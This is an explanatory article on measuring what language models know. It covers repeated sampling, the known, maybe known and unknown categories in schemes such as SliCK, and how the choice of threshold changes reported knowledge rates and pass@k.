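# The "Maybe Known" Category in Tests of What a Language Model Knows, and the Effect of the Threshold

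## Why a single answer does not show whether a model knows a fact

In research on language models, a fact is "maybe known" if a model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Researchers need this category between "known" and "unknown" because a model can give different answers to the same question. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. Given a question, it continues the text with something that looks like an answer. Any facts it has retained are stored in its billions of numerical parameters rather than in a list that people could read, so the usual way to find out what it knows is to ask.

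### The test and its vocabulary

The usual way to ask a model for a fact is closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question, with no documents or search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) gave the task this name and compared it to an exam taken without notes. A person or a program grades the model's output against a reference answer, called the gold answer. Test writers keep the questions short so that grading stays easy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with one indisputable answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Its successor, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), keeps the ban on tools, since a model with a search engine could answer without having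 stored the fact.

A model's probabilities can become an answer in two ways. If the program takes the most probable token at every step, the result is the greedy answer, and the same prompt should give the same text every time. If it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, the result is a sampled answer, which may differ from one draw to the next. A setting called temperature governs how much it differs. Where the model assigns a raw score z to each possible token, the probability of token i at temperature T is

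p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

with the sum running over all tokens j. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift weight towards the favourites, and as T approaches 0 the favourite takes everything, which is why papers write the greedy answer as "temperature 0". *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses both methods side by side: greedy answers to score a model's accuracy, and 50 sampled answers per item at temperature 1 to look for knowledge that the greedy answer does not bring out.

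Many tests also use a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved example questions before the real one. The examples mostly set the answer format, so that the model replies with a name rather than an essay. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters.

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. Here it means a wrong answer stated as fact, so a model that replies "I don't know" has not hallucinated. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for this strict sense in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, and found that only 35% of the papers they audited define the word as a confident or plausible error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of the first author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts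 it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Any one of these answers, seen alone, would have looked as if it came from a model that knew the date.

### One question, two answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The correct answer is Punta Gorda. They asked the question with ten different few-shot prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question, and took the greedy answer each time, so there was no random sampling. The model answered Punta Gorda under some prompts and Belmopan, the capital of Belize, under others, even though only the example questions about other places had changed.

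Random sampling can also change whether a model's answer is right. When asked what kind of work the journalist Scott McGrew does, the model gave ten greedy answers, all wrong, including "film director" and "actor". When Gekhman and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 instead, the answers included both "journalist" and "musician".

A tester who asks only once can underestimate or overestimate what the model knows. Belmopan would be an unlucky miss, leading the tester to record a fact as unknown when the model can at least sometimes produce it. "Journalist" would be a lucky hit. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three attempts out of ten. A single attempt would be recorded as "known" with probability 0.3 and "unknown" with probability 0.7, but neither record would show that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

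*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, suggests that models newer than PaLM 2-S still answer inconsistently. The 18 models tested could solve nearly every task on some attempt, but their results varied across repeated attempts and small changes of wording. This inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about the recall of facts.

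One answer per question gives a good estimate of how often a model is right across a whole benchmark, because misses and lucky hits average out over thousands of questions. Wei and colleagues expected low variation between runs of SimpleQA for this reason. But two very different models can get the same score. A model that scores 50% may always get the same half of the questions right, or it may get every question right half the time. The first model has gaps in what it can recall, while the second can produce every fact in the test but none of them reliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) aimed to classify individual facts, so it called a single response "a noisy estimator" and used eight answers to every question. Eight answers also made it possible to distinguish a model that gives the right answer at least once, which the paper calls availability,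 from one that gives it every time, which it calls robustness.

### From one answer to a correctness rate

The early tests took one answer per fact. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a probe called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), built from fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". The paper counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing word. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template for each relation, restricted the answers to single tokens, and checked whether the right word ranked first among about 21,000 candidates. On about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, the larger version of BERT, a 2018 Google model, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over the 41 relations.

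Their own results show how much this rule leaves out. The right word was among BERT's top ten in around 60% of cases. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, Rome and Florence both had a log probability of −1.8 to one decimal place, or about 17% each. Florence is correct, but Rome was listed first, so by the definition BERT did not know the fact. For the place where Adolphe Adam died, BERT gave the correct answer, Paris, a probability of about 61%, and the fact counts as known. If the test had drawn words at random from these probabilities, it would have produced Florence about one time in six and missed Paris about four times in ten. The two facts differ in degree, but scoring only the first word classes one as known and the other as unknown.

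Petroni and colleagues granted that another template might have worked better for some relations, and described their figures as a lower bound on what the models know. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound by finding better prompts automatically. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT's first choice was Intel. For "DirectX is created by ___", it was Microsoft, which is right. Microsoft's probability was about 11% under both wordings, and very slightly lower under the second, but Intel's fell from about 35% to 10%. A model's first choice can therefore change from wrong to right even when the probability it gives the right answer barely changes. Over the whole test, using the best single prompt for each relation raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several prompts raised it to 39.6%.

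The phrase "lower bound" accounts for facts that a poorly worded prompt fails to bring out, but not for lucky guesses. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some relations in LAMA have very lopsided answers. For native language, more than half of the gold answers are French. A rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation scores 22.0%. Some of BERT's 31.1% may well come from guesses of this kind, and a single correct answer does not show whether the model guessed or knew the fact.

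Roberts and colleagues used free-text answers instead of fill-in-the-blank ones. They fine-tuned T5, another Google model, to answer trivia questions, and their best version correctly answered just over 60% of the test questions in TriviaQA, a collection from quiz-league websites. But they still took the most likely token at each step and graded the single answer this produced.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". To train it they needed a target value for each question, and a single answer would have given them only a 0 or a 1. So they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, with ten solved examples in the prompt, and calculated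 the fraction that were correct, which is called the correctness rate.

They fed it into training by simple repetition. If 20 of the 30 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". The training loss for that question, when the model predicts a probability q, is

−20 log q − 10 log(1 − q),

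which is smallest at q = 20/30. The copies therefore pull the prediction towards the correctness rate itself, and a question that the model gets right two times in three has a target of two thirds. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether such a question counts as known.

The method, which used the correctness rate as a training target, worked well on questions like those in training. Kadavath and colleagues called a TriviaQA question known if its correctness rate was above 0.5, and their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, ranked a known question above an unknown one about 86% of the time. On other kinds of task, the predicted probabilities were often badly off. The team also adjusted the threshold to suit the data. Few questions in a set of school mathematics problems had a correctness rate above 0.5, so the team sometimes used a threshold of 0.25 for that set.

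Later work uses repeated answers as a measurement. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1 and found that, in every model they tried, the most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it came up. A model can still repeat an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it replied "2" or "3" in all ten trials, though the answer is one. Gekhman and colleagues gave the correctness rate the symbol P_Correct, which the literature often uses, and noted that it is related to the training label for P(IK).

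Measuring the rate of correct answers over repeated samples removes much of the noise of a single answer, but it does not remove guessing. A model that answers "French" to every question about a person's native language will be right ten times out of ten about a French speaker, even if it has stored nothing about that person. Kadavath and colleagues report a purer case of guessing, which they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four. This is one reason test writers prefer questions with a single, hard-to-guess answer.

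### Known, maybe known and unknown

A correctness rate is a number between 0 and 1, but most uses of it require a decision about each fact, so researchers divide the scale into categories. In the simplest version, a fact is known if the model gets it right on every attempt, unknown if the model never gets it right, and maybe known otherwise. The threshold is the correctness rate at which a fact passes from one category to the next. It doesn't have to be at either end of the scale; one team may count a fact as known at 0.5, another only at 1. SliCK, the scheme of Gekhman and colleagues, has four categories. The two in the middle held 40% of the facts in their data, which is too many to ignore.

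People who choose fine-tuning data need to tell whether a training example matches what the model already knows or adds something new, because new facts may make the model hallucinate more. People who want to teach a model to decline when it lacks the answer must first decide which questions it should answer with "I don't know." *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model only whether it knows the answer, yes or no. Checking that reply requires evidence from the model's actual answers, and a fact the model gets right four times in ten is not clearly known or unknown.

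Relying on single answers can also distort comparisons of what different models know. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) compares the facts that models from different families know and do not know. For each pair of models, it divides the number of facts that both know by the number that at least one knows, and does the same for unknown facts. The overlap is 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. Averaging over many facts protects an overall benchmark score from chance errors, but it does little for this comparison, which depends on the label of each fact. If chance decides which borderline facts each model gets right, two models will seem to share less knowledge than they do.

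## How repeated answers are sorted into known, maybe known and unknown

To turn a set of graded answers into one of these labels, researchers have to decide how many answers to collect, how the model should produce them and where to put the thresholds. Gekhman and colleagues made these choices for SliCK in 2024. Several later teams used modified versions of it, so a fact can count as known in one paper and unknown in another even if the model gives the same answers.

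### Four categories from 170 answers

Gekhman and colleagues labeled each training question in a fine-tuning experiment to show whether PaLM 2-S already had the answer. They took the questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata, which stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Paris, location, France). EntityQuestions turns this fact into the question "Where is Paris located?", with the object, France, as the gold answer.

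For each question they went through four steps:

1. They built the ten few-shot prompts, drawing the four solved examples in each at random from questions with the same relation.
2. With each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5. This gave 17 answers per prompt and 170 per question, of which 10 were greedy and 160 sampled.
3. They compared every answer with the gold answer.
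4. They calculated two correctness rates, one for the 10 greedy answers and one for the 160 sampled answers.

Labelling the whole dataset in this way took more than 15 million answers.

The paper writes the correctness rate as P_Correct(q, a; M, T), for a question q, a gold answer a, a model M and a temperature T. The greedy rate is the case T = 0, and the sampled rate is the case T > 0. If we leave out q, a and M, which stay the same throughout, the conditions are these:

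| Category | Condition | Example question (gold answer) | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 1 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: always Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P_Correct(T = 0) < 1 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Punta Gorda with some prompts, Belmopan with others |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0 and P_Correct(T > 0) > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
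| Unknown | P_Correct(T ≥ 0) = 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

The paper groups HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together as Known. A fact counts as Known if at least one of the model's 170 answers is correct.

The 160 sampled answers affect a fact's category only when all ten greedy answers are wrong, and then they decide between WeaklyKnown and Unknown. If even one greedy answer is correct, the fact is HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the difference between HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown shows only whether a different set of solved examples can change the answer. MaybeKnown covers facts that the model gets right with anywhere from one to nine of the ten prompts.

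Gekhman and colleagues set such a low threshold for Known because they assumed that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. Within Known, they gave priority to the greedy answers because they reasoned that a model that knows a fact should give it consistently.

The team could not check the labels directly, because there is no independent record of what PaLM 2-S knows. Instead, they tested how well the categories predicted the model's answers after fine-tuning. They trained the model on a natural mix of all four categories, stopped when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, and tested it on questions it had not seen in training. Accuracy followed the intended order of the categories, with large gaps between them. The model correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and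 1.8% of the Unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried to find unknown facts using P(True), a score from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues. The tester shows the model the gold answer and reads off the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. When the researchers used a low P(True) to pick out about as many unknown facts as SliCK did, the fine-tuned model could answer far more of them than of SliCK's. They call this comparison preliminary, but it suggests that asking a model for the answer is a better way to find what it doesn't know than asking it to confirm the answer.

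### Always, sometimes and never

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reduced SliCK to three categories. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small number of new parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The team wanted to find out how many new facts LoRA could add to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, without damaging the model's existing abilities. Their 21,036 questions came from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia.

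They too used ten prompts with four solved examples each, though they took the examples from TriviaQA and did not match them to the question. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model gets it right with every prompt (P_Correct = 1), Unknown if it never does (P_Correct = 0), and MaybeKnown if it sometimes does. One table in the paper prints P_Correct > 0 beside Unknown, but this must be a misprint, because the text gives zero. Llama always gave Turin as the place where the Alfa Romeo MiTo is assembled. It sometimes gave Netflix as the channel of the series *Daredevil*, and it never gave Matthew Barlow when asked to name a member of the band Ashes of Ares. (A band has more than one member, so the model could have named another one and still received no credit.)

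The definitions do not specify whether the ten answers are greedy or sampled. The only hint is a later passage that counts the original model's different answers "in greedy search", so they are most likely greedy, with one answer per prompt. If so, the scheme is SliCK without its sampled answers, and facts labelled WeaklyKnown in SliCK count as Unknown because the model never gets them right with greedy decoding.

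Pletenev and colleagues used the labels to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They counted a move from Unknown to HighlyKnown, for example, as a positive shift, and a move from HighlyKnown to MaybeKnown as a negative one. Because a fact is HighlyKnown only if all ten answers are correct, a single new error counts as a negative shift.

A fact can also be classed as Unknown because the model declined to answer. A refusal does not contain the gold answer, so it counts as a wrong answer. The original Llama declined about 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After fine-tuning, the model almost never declined, and some facts moved out of Unknown only because it had started to answer.

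### Percentages in place of always and never

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, by contrast, drops the greedy answers. It needed many more labels than SliCK. The team built a bank of 791,060 facts from a July 2025 copy of Arabic Wikipedia and focused on Arab culture as a hard case, because models see little text about most of these facts in training.

The language model GLM-5.2, which the team kept out of the tests, wrote one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact, without translating one from the other. The bank also stores one or more gold answers to each question, the Wikipedia sentence that supports them, and a popularity score based on page views. A language model judge checked every fact against its supporting sentence. The team spread the facts over 13 subject areas and ten levels of popularity so that the bank would not cover only famous people and places.

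The team tested five models whose parameters anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B from Google, Qwen3.6-35B from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. The number before the "B" in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions. With two languages, each model had about 1.58 million questions to answer. Collecting 170 answers per question, as SliCK does, would have required about 269 million answers from each model. The team collected eight per question instead, or just under 13 million per model.

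All eight answers were sampled at temperature 0.7. The prompt contained the question and an instruction to answer concisely, with no solved examples. Each model ran in its default mode, so Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss wrote out some reasoning before answering and the other three did not. A program then searched each reply for the gold answer or an accepted variant. Replies that hedged did not count as correct, even if they contained the gold answer.

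A fact is labelled known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight answers, this means six or more correct for known, two to five for weak, and none or one for unknown. Depending on the model, between 2% and 9% of the facts labelled unknown had one correct answer.

The percentages are based only on valid answers, which leave out those that the model failed to finish and that contained no answer. The team excluded a question if fewer than half of its answers were valid. One correct answer can lead to different labels depending on how many answers were valid. If exactly four were valid, it would make 25% and the fact would be labeled weak.

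Compared with SliCK, these thresholds make it easier for a fact to count as fully known, since the model may make a mistake or two, and also easier for it to count as unknown. Fewer facts therefore fall into the middle category.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, use similar percentages, but only as a guide. They sort questions into mastered, confused and missing in order to choose training material for each group: related facts for what the model has mastered, clearer and more specific questions for what it confuses, and basic facts for what it lacks. They sample 16 answers to each question and grade them. Then they give the model itself a prompt with the question, the gold answer, the graded samples, the average accuracy and the average uncertainty, and the model picks the label. Uncertainty here is

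U = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ),

where n is the number of tokens in an answer and p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gave to token t. An answer made up of likely tokens has a low U.

The prompt suggests the label "mastered" for an accuracy of 0.80 or more, "missing" for 0.20 or less, and "confused" for anything between. The upper threshold can drop by 0.10 if the answers look coherent and consistently correct, and the lower one can rise by 0.10 if they look like random guesses. With 16 answers, "mastered" normally requires at least 13 correct answers, or 12 with the adjusted threshold, and "missing" allows at most 3, or 4 if adjusted. But the prompt also tells the model to decide the label by the observed pattern of answers, so the correctness rate alone doesn't determine it.

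The benchmark in *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has no middle category. It tests nine models for various kinds of honesty, including answering the questions they know. A question counts as known if the model can answer it correctly when sampled repeatedly, but *BEHONEST* does not state in its main text what share of the samples must be correct. The team then takes a greedy answer and calculates the answer rate, the number of correct answers divided by the number of known questions. GPT-4o had the highest answer rate, at 95.5%, and Llama2-7b had the lowest, at 88.0%.

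In this design, the sampled answers show what the model could say, and the greedy answer shows whether it does. The results are harder to interpret because the threshold, the share of sampled answers that must be correct, is not given. A low threshold would include many facts that the model gets right only occasionally. The greedy answer would often miss these, so the same model would have a lower answer rate.

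### Sorting the wrong answers

A model that makes the same mistake every time has a correctness rate of zero, and so does a model that gives a new wrong answer at each attempt. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separate the two. They asked models 3,000 questions seven times each, and took one greedy answer and six sampled ones. If at least one of the seven is correct, the fact falls into one of three known categories:

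- highly known, if all seven answers are correct;
- maybe known, if the greedy answer is correct but at least one sampled answer is wrong;
- weakly known, if the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is correct.

The paper attributes these definitions to SliCK, but SliCK's definitions are different. In SliCK, a fact with ten correct greedy answers is HighlyKnown even if many of the sampled answers are wrong, whereas Fang and Tang would call it maybe known. SliCK's MaybeKnown depends on the greedy answer changing from prompt to prompt, which can't be observed with only one greedy answer. The shares of "maybe known" facts in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

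If all seven answers are wrong, Fang and Tang calculate a confidence score,

P_Confidence = max(fᵢ)/n,

where fᵢ is the number of times wrong answer i occurs and n is the number of answers. A fact is a "confident unknown" if the score is 1, which means that the model always gives the same wrong answer. It is an "unconfident unknown" if all the wrong answers are different, and a "may confident unknown" if some of them repeat. Their illustration is the largest planet in the solar system. A model that always answers Saturn is confident and wrong. One that wavers between Saturn and Mars belongs in the middle group.

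When a question has few plausible answers, pure guessing will usually look like partial confidence under this split. In the same illustration, a model would have to give seven different wrong answers to land in the unconfident group, and there are only seven planets besides Jupiter. A model that picked among those seven at random would give seven different answers less than 1% of the time.

Fang and Tang rank the six categories from highly known down to confident unknown, and combine them into a score,

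Category Score = Σ (7 − i) · rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the share of facts in category i. A model whose facts were all unconfident unknowns would score 3, and one whose facts were all confident unknowns would score 1, although neither gets anything right. The equal steps between categories are a matter of choice. The split does reveal something that a single unknown category would hide, however. Among the models they compared, the more accurate ones had more facts in the top two categories, but they also had more confident unknowns.

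Some of these may be correct answers, because Fang and Tang grade by exact match. A model that always gave the right answer in a form the grader rejected would also appear confidently wrong.

Chen and colleagues sort facts into mastered, confused and missing, but one of their examples would fit better in the scheme of known, maybe known and unknown. Asked when the band Linkin Park released *One More Light*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two fine-tuned versions of it all answered 17 June 2016. The album came out on 19 May 2017. Chen and colleagues present this as an example of missing knowledge, but their prompt describes missing facts as those that produce scattered guesses or high uncertainty. A firm, repeated error has no obvious place in their three categories.

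### Two facts under six rules

Suppose a model gets fact A right in 7 of 10 greedy answers and 104 of 160 sampled answers (65%). It gets fact B right in none of the 10 greedy answers and 12 of the 160 sampled answers (7.5%). The table shows how each rule would classify these two facts if prompts, temperature and grading were the same, and if smaller samples were correct at the same rates.

| Scheme | Top category | Bottom category | Fact A | Fact B |
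|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues (SliCK) | All 10 greedy answers correct | None of 170 answers correct | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
| Pletenev and colleagues | All 10 answers correct | None of 10 correct | MaybeKnown | Unknown, if the answers are greedy |
| *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* | At least 75% of 8 samples correct | Under 25% correct | Weak | Unknown |
| Fang and Tang | All 7 answers correct | None of 7 correct | Usually maybe known or weakly known | Weakly known or one of the unknowns |
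| Chen and colleagues | About 80% or more of 16 samples correct | About 20% or less correct | Confused | Missing |
| Chern and colleagues | Correct on repeated sampling, share not stated | Otherwise | Known, unless the required share is above 65% | Unknown, unless the required share is 7.5% or less |

Fact A ends up in a middle category under nearly every rule that has one. Fang and Tang take one greedy answer, so the exact label they give depends on luck. If the answer comes from one of the three prompts that fail, the fact is weakly known at best. The eight-sample rule also depends partly on luck. A model with a true accuracy of 65% on the fact would get at least six of eight answers right about 43% of the time, and the fact would then count as known.

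The schemes disagree more sharply on fact B. In SliCK, the ten wrong greedy answers rule out HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown, and the 12 correct samples rule out Unknown, so the fact is WeaklyKnown, which counts as Known. A three-way split based only on greedy answers labels the same fact Unknown, because all ten of those answers are wrong. Someone choosing unfamiliar facts for a fine-tuning experiment would therefore include fact B under the three-way split but exclude it under SliCK.

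Pletenev and colleagues do not name their decoding method when they define the categories, and the method can change how a fact is classified. If they had sampled one answer per prompt, fact B would have had a chance of 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or about 54%, of producing at least one correct answer and becoming MaybeKnown.

### Never correct or seldom correct

SliCK calls a fact unknown only if the model never gets it right, while the percentage rules allow an occasional right answer. The argument for SliCK's rule is that even one right answer shows some knowledge of the fact. This is convincing when the answer is hard to guess, because a model with no knowledge of the fact would be very unlikely to give Punta Gorda or Hubbard County, even in 170 attempts.

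It is much less convincing for a question like the one about Scott McGrew's work. Suppose a model has stored nothing about McGrew and picks at random from 20 common occupations, one of which is journalist. The probability that it answers "journalist" at least once in 160 samples is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or more than 99.9%, so SliCK would almost certainly count the fact as Known. Under the eight-sample rule, the fact would be classified as unknown unless at least two answers were correct, and the chance of that is only about 6%.

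The results after fine-tuning do not show how many WeaklyKnown facts are of this kind. The model answered 14.1% of them correctly, compared with 1.8% of the Unknown ones, which could mean that it had some faint knowledge of the WeaklyKnown facts. But guessing could also explain part of the difference, because questions with few plausible answers are still easier to guess after fine-tuning.

A rule that labels a fact unknown when the model is seldom right makes the opposite mistake. If a model names an obscure county correctly once in eight attempts, it very probably has some record of the fact, yet the rule classes the fact as unknown. A better rule would require more correct answers where guessing is easy and fewer where it is hard, but none of the fixed thresholds does this. The prompt that Chen and colleagues use mentions random guessing but relies on the model to recognise it.

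### Greedy answers and sampled answers

The schemes also differ in how much weight they give a greedy answer. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, and at temperature 1 it gives the right one 55% of the time, whatever the prompt. The greedy answer is always the more probable one, so all ten greedy answers are correct and the fact is HighlyKnown in SliCK. At temperature 0.7 the right answer comes up about 57% of the time, so a rule that requires 75% of samples to be correct would normally classify the fact as weak.

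If the two probabilities are swapped, the greedy answer is always wrong, but about 40% of the samples at temperature 0.5 are still correct, so SliCK labels the fact WeaklyKnown. The swap therefore moves the fact from HighlyKnown to WeaklyKnown, skipping MaybeKnown. At temperature 0.7, about 43% of the samples are correct, and the percentage rule labels the fact weak, as before.

Greedy answers thus exaggerate small differences in probability near the point where the right answer becomes the most probable one. They also hide large differences, since a right answer with a probability of 55% and one with 99% are both always scored as correct. But a system running at temperature 0 gives its users the greedy answer, so it matters there which answer is most probable. Sampled answers show more about how much probability the model gives the right answer, although the share that are correct depends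 on the temperature.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* justifies leaving out the greedy test by saying that the paper's labels are stable when the team recalculates them from fewer samples. That stability helps show how many samples are enough, but not whether a greedy test would give the same labels. In the swapped example, a model could produce the right answer in about 43% of its samples every time the team repeated the test and still get the greedy answer wrong every time.

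## How the threshold changes the amount of knowledge measured

Testers report how much a model knows as its knowledge rate, the share of tested facts that count as known. Moving the threshold can double or triple this rate, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### The knowledge rate as a curve

Suppose a test has N facts and the model's correctness rate on fact i is pᵢ. The knowledge rate at threshold t is

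K(t) = (number of facts with pᵢ ≥ t) / N.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for mathematics problems, calls it Cover@τ, and plots it for every threshold between 0 and 1.

K(t) never rises as t rises, because a fact that meets a high threshold also meets every lower one. At t = 0 every fact counts as known, so K(0) is 100% for every model. The most lenient useful rule counts a fact as known if at least one answer is correct. With n answers per fact, this rule gives K(1/n).

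A three-way split reads the curve at two points. With a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, the known share is K(b), the unknown share is 1 − K(a), and the maybe-known share is

K(a) − K(b).

The maybe-known category therefore grows as the tester moves the two thresholds apart, and it disappears if they meet.

The area under the curve also has a simple meaning. Take a single fact with correctness rate p. As t runs from 0 to 1, the fact counts as known until t passes p, so it adds p to the area. Averaged over all facts, this gives

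∫₀¹ K(t) dt = (1/N) Σ pᵢ,

which is the accuracy one would expect from a test with one sampled answer per question. An ordinary benchmark score is thus the average of the knowledge rate over all thresholds. It need not equal the knowledge rate at the threshold a tester has chosen. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, for example, Gemma-4-12B knew 6.5% of the Arabic facts at the 75% threshold, but its single-answer accuracy, on a slightly smaller set of the same questions, was 8.5%. Facts below the threshold add to the accuracy whenever the model happens to get them right, and here they added more than the model lost through occasional errors on known facts.

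### Two models with the same score

Two models can both score 50% but have different curves. Suppose model A always gets the same half of the facts right, and model B gets every fact right half the time, an example Dragoi and colleagues also use. K(t) for model A is 50% at every threshold above zero, while for model B it is 100% up to t = 0.5 and zero beyond.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
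| Average accuracy of a single answer | 50% | 50% |
| Known if at least 25% of answers are correct | 50% | 100% |
| Known if at least 75% of answers are correct | 50% | 0% |
| Maybe known (between 25% and 75%) | 0% | 100% |
| At least one of four answers correct | 50% | 94% |
| All four answers correct | 50% | 6% |

If two models have the same accuracy but different curves, the curves must cross, because the areas under them are equal. Which model appears to know more therefore depends on the threshold the tester picks.

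The last two rows of the table use measures that are common in tests of reasoning and programming. The first, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a question with correctness rate p this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Dragoi and colleagues proved that pass@k is a weighted average of the curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ K(t) dt.

For k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight and the formula gives the unweighted area. As k grows, the weight moves towards t = 0, so pass@k more closely resembles the most lenient rule. The chance that all k answers to a question are correct is pᵏ. By the same argument, the weight for this measure is k tᵏ⁻¹, which favours thresholds near 1. *Humanity's First Exam* reports both measures for four answers and treats the difference as the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. This gap is zero for Model A and 88 percentage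 points for Model B.

### One set of answers, several totals

The SliCK experiment shows how much the totals can differ for a real model. Gekhman and colleagues list the number of training questions in each category: 19,528 HighlyKnown, 20,674 MaybeKnown, 13,825 WeaklyKnown and 27,673 Unknown, for a total of 81,700. Adding the three known categories one at a time, in that order, gives three possible measures of how much PaLM 2-S knows.

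| Rule for "known" | Facts that pass | Knowledge rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 greedy answers correct | 19,528 | 23.9% |
| At least 1 of 10 greedy answers correct | 40,202 | 49.2% |
| At least 1 of all 170 answers correct | 54,027 | 66.1% |

The model knows 24%, 49% or 66% of the facts, depending on the rule. The first two figures are K(1) and K(0.1) for the greedy answers. The third also uses the 160 sampled answers, so it reflects both a more lenient threshold and a different way of producing answers.

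These percentages, calculated from the counts, differ slightly from those in the paper's footnote. MaybeKnown is 25% by the counts and 23% in the footnote, and Unknown is 34% by the counts and 36% in the footnote. The two middle categories together hold 42% of the facts by the counts and 40% by the footnote's figures.

The three rules also give different rates on questions outside the training set. On the 10,481 test questions about the same kinds of fact, the rates are 24%, 49% and 67%. On 5,848 questions about seven other relations, such as who wrote a book or who owns a company, they are 25%, 51% and 65%.

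The category counts do not determine the shape of the curve between the thresholds. A MaybeKnown fact may have anywhere from one to nine correct greedy answers out of ten. The model's average greedy accuracy on the training questions would be about 26% if every MaybeKnown fact had one correct answer, and about 47% if every one had nine. Readers who have only a study's category counts cannot tell where in this range the model's accuracy lies.

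Pletenev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 21,036 facts and classified 2,732 as HighlyKnown, 3,931 as MaybeKnown and 14,373 as Unknown. The model therefore knows 13% of the facts under the strict rule, which counts only HighlyKnown facts, and 32% under the lenient rule, which also counts MaybeKnown facts.

The two papers report that 68% of facts are unknown to Llama and 34% to PaLM 2-S, but part of this difference comes from the rules for classifying facts. Without SliCK's sampled answers, which Pletenev and colleagues most likely left out, the unknown share for PaLM 2-S would have been 51%. The remaining difference between 51% and 68% does not show which model knows more, because the unknown share also depends on the questions. Pletenev and colleagues balanced popular subjects with obscure ones, and they remark that the same Llama model highly knows most of the questions in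 TriviaQA.

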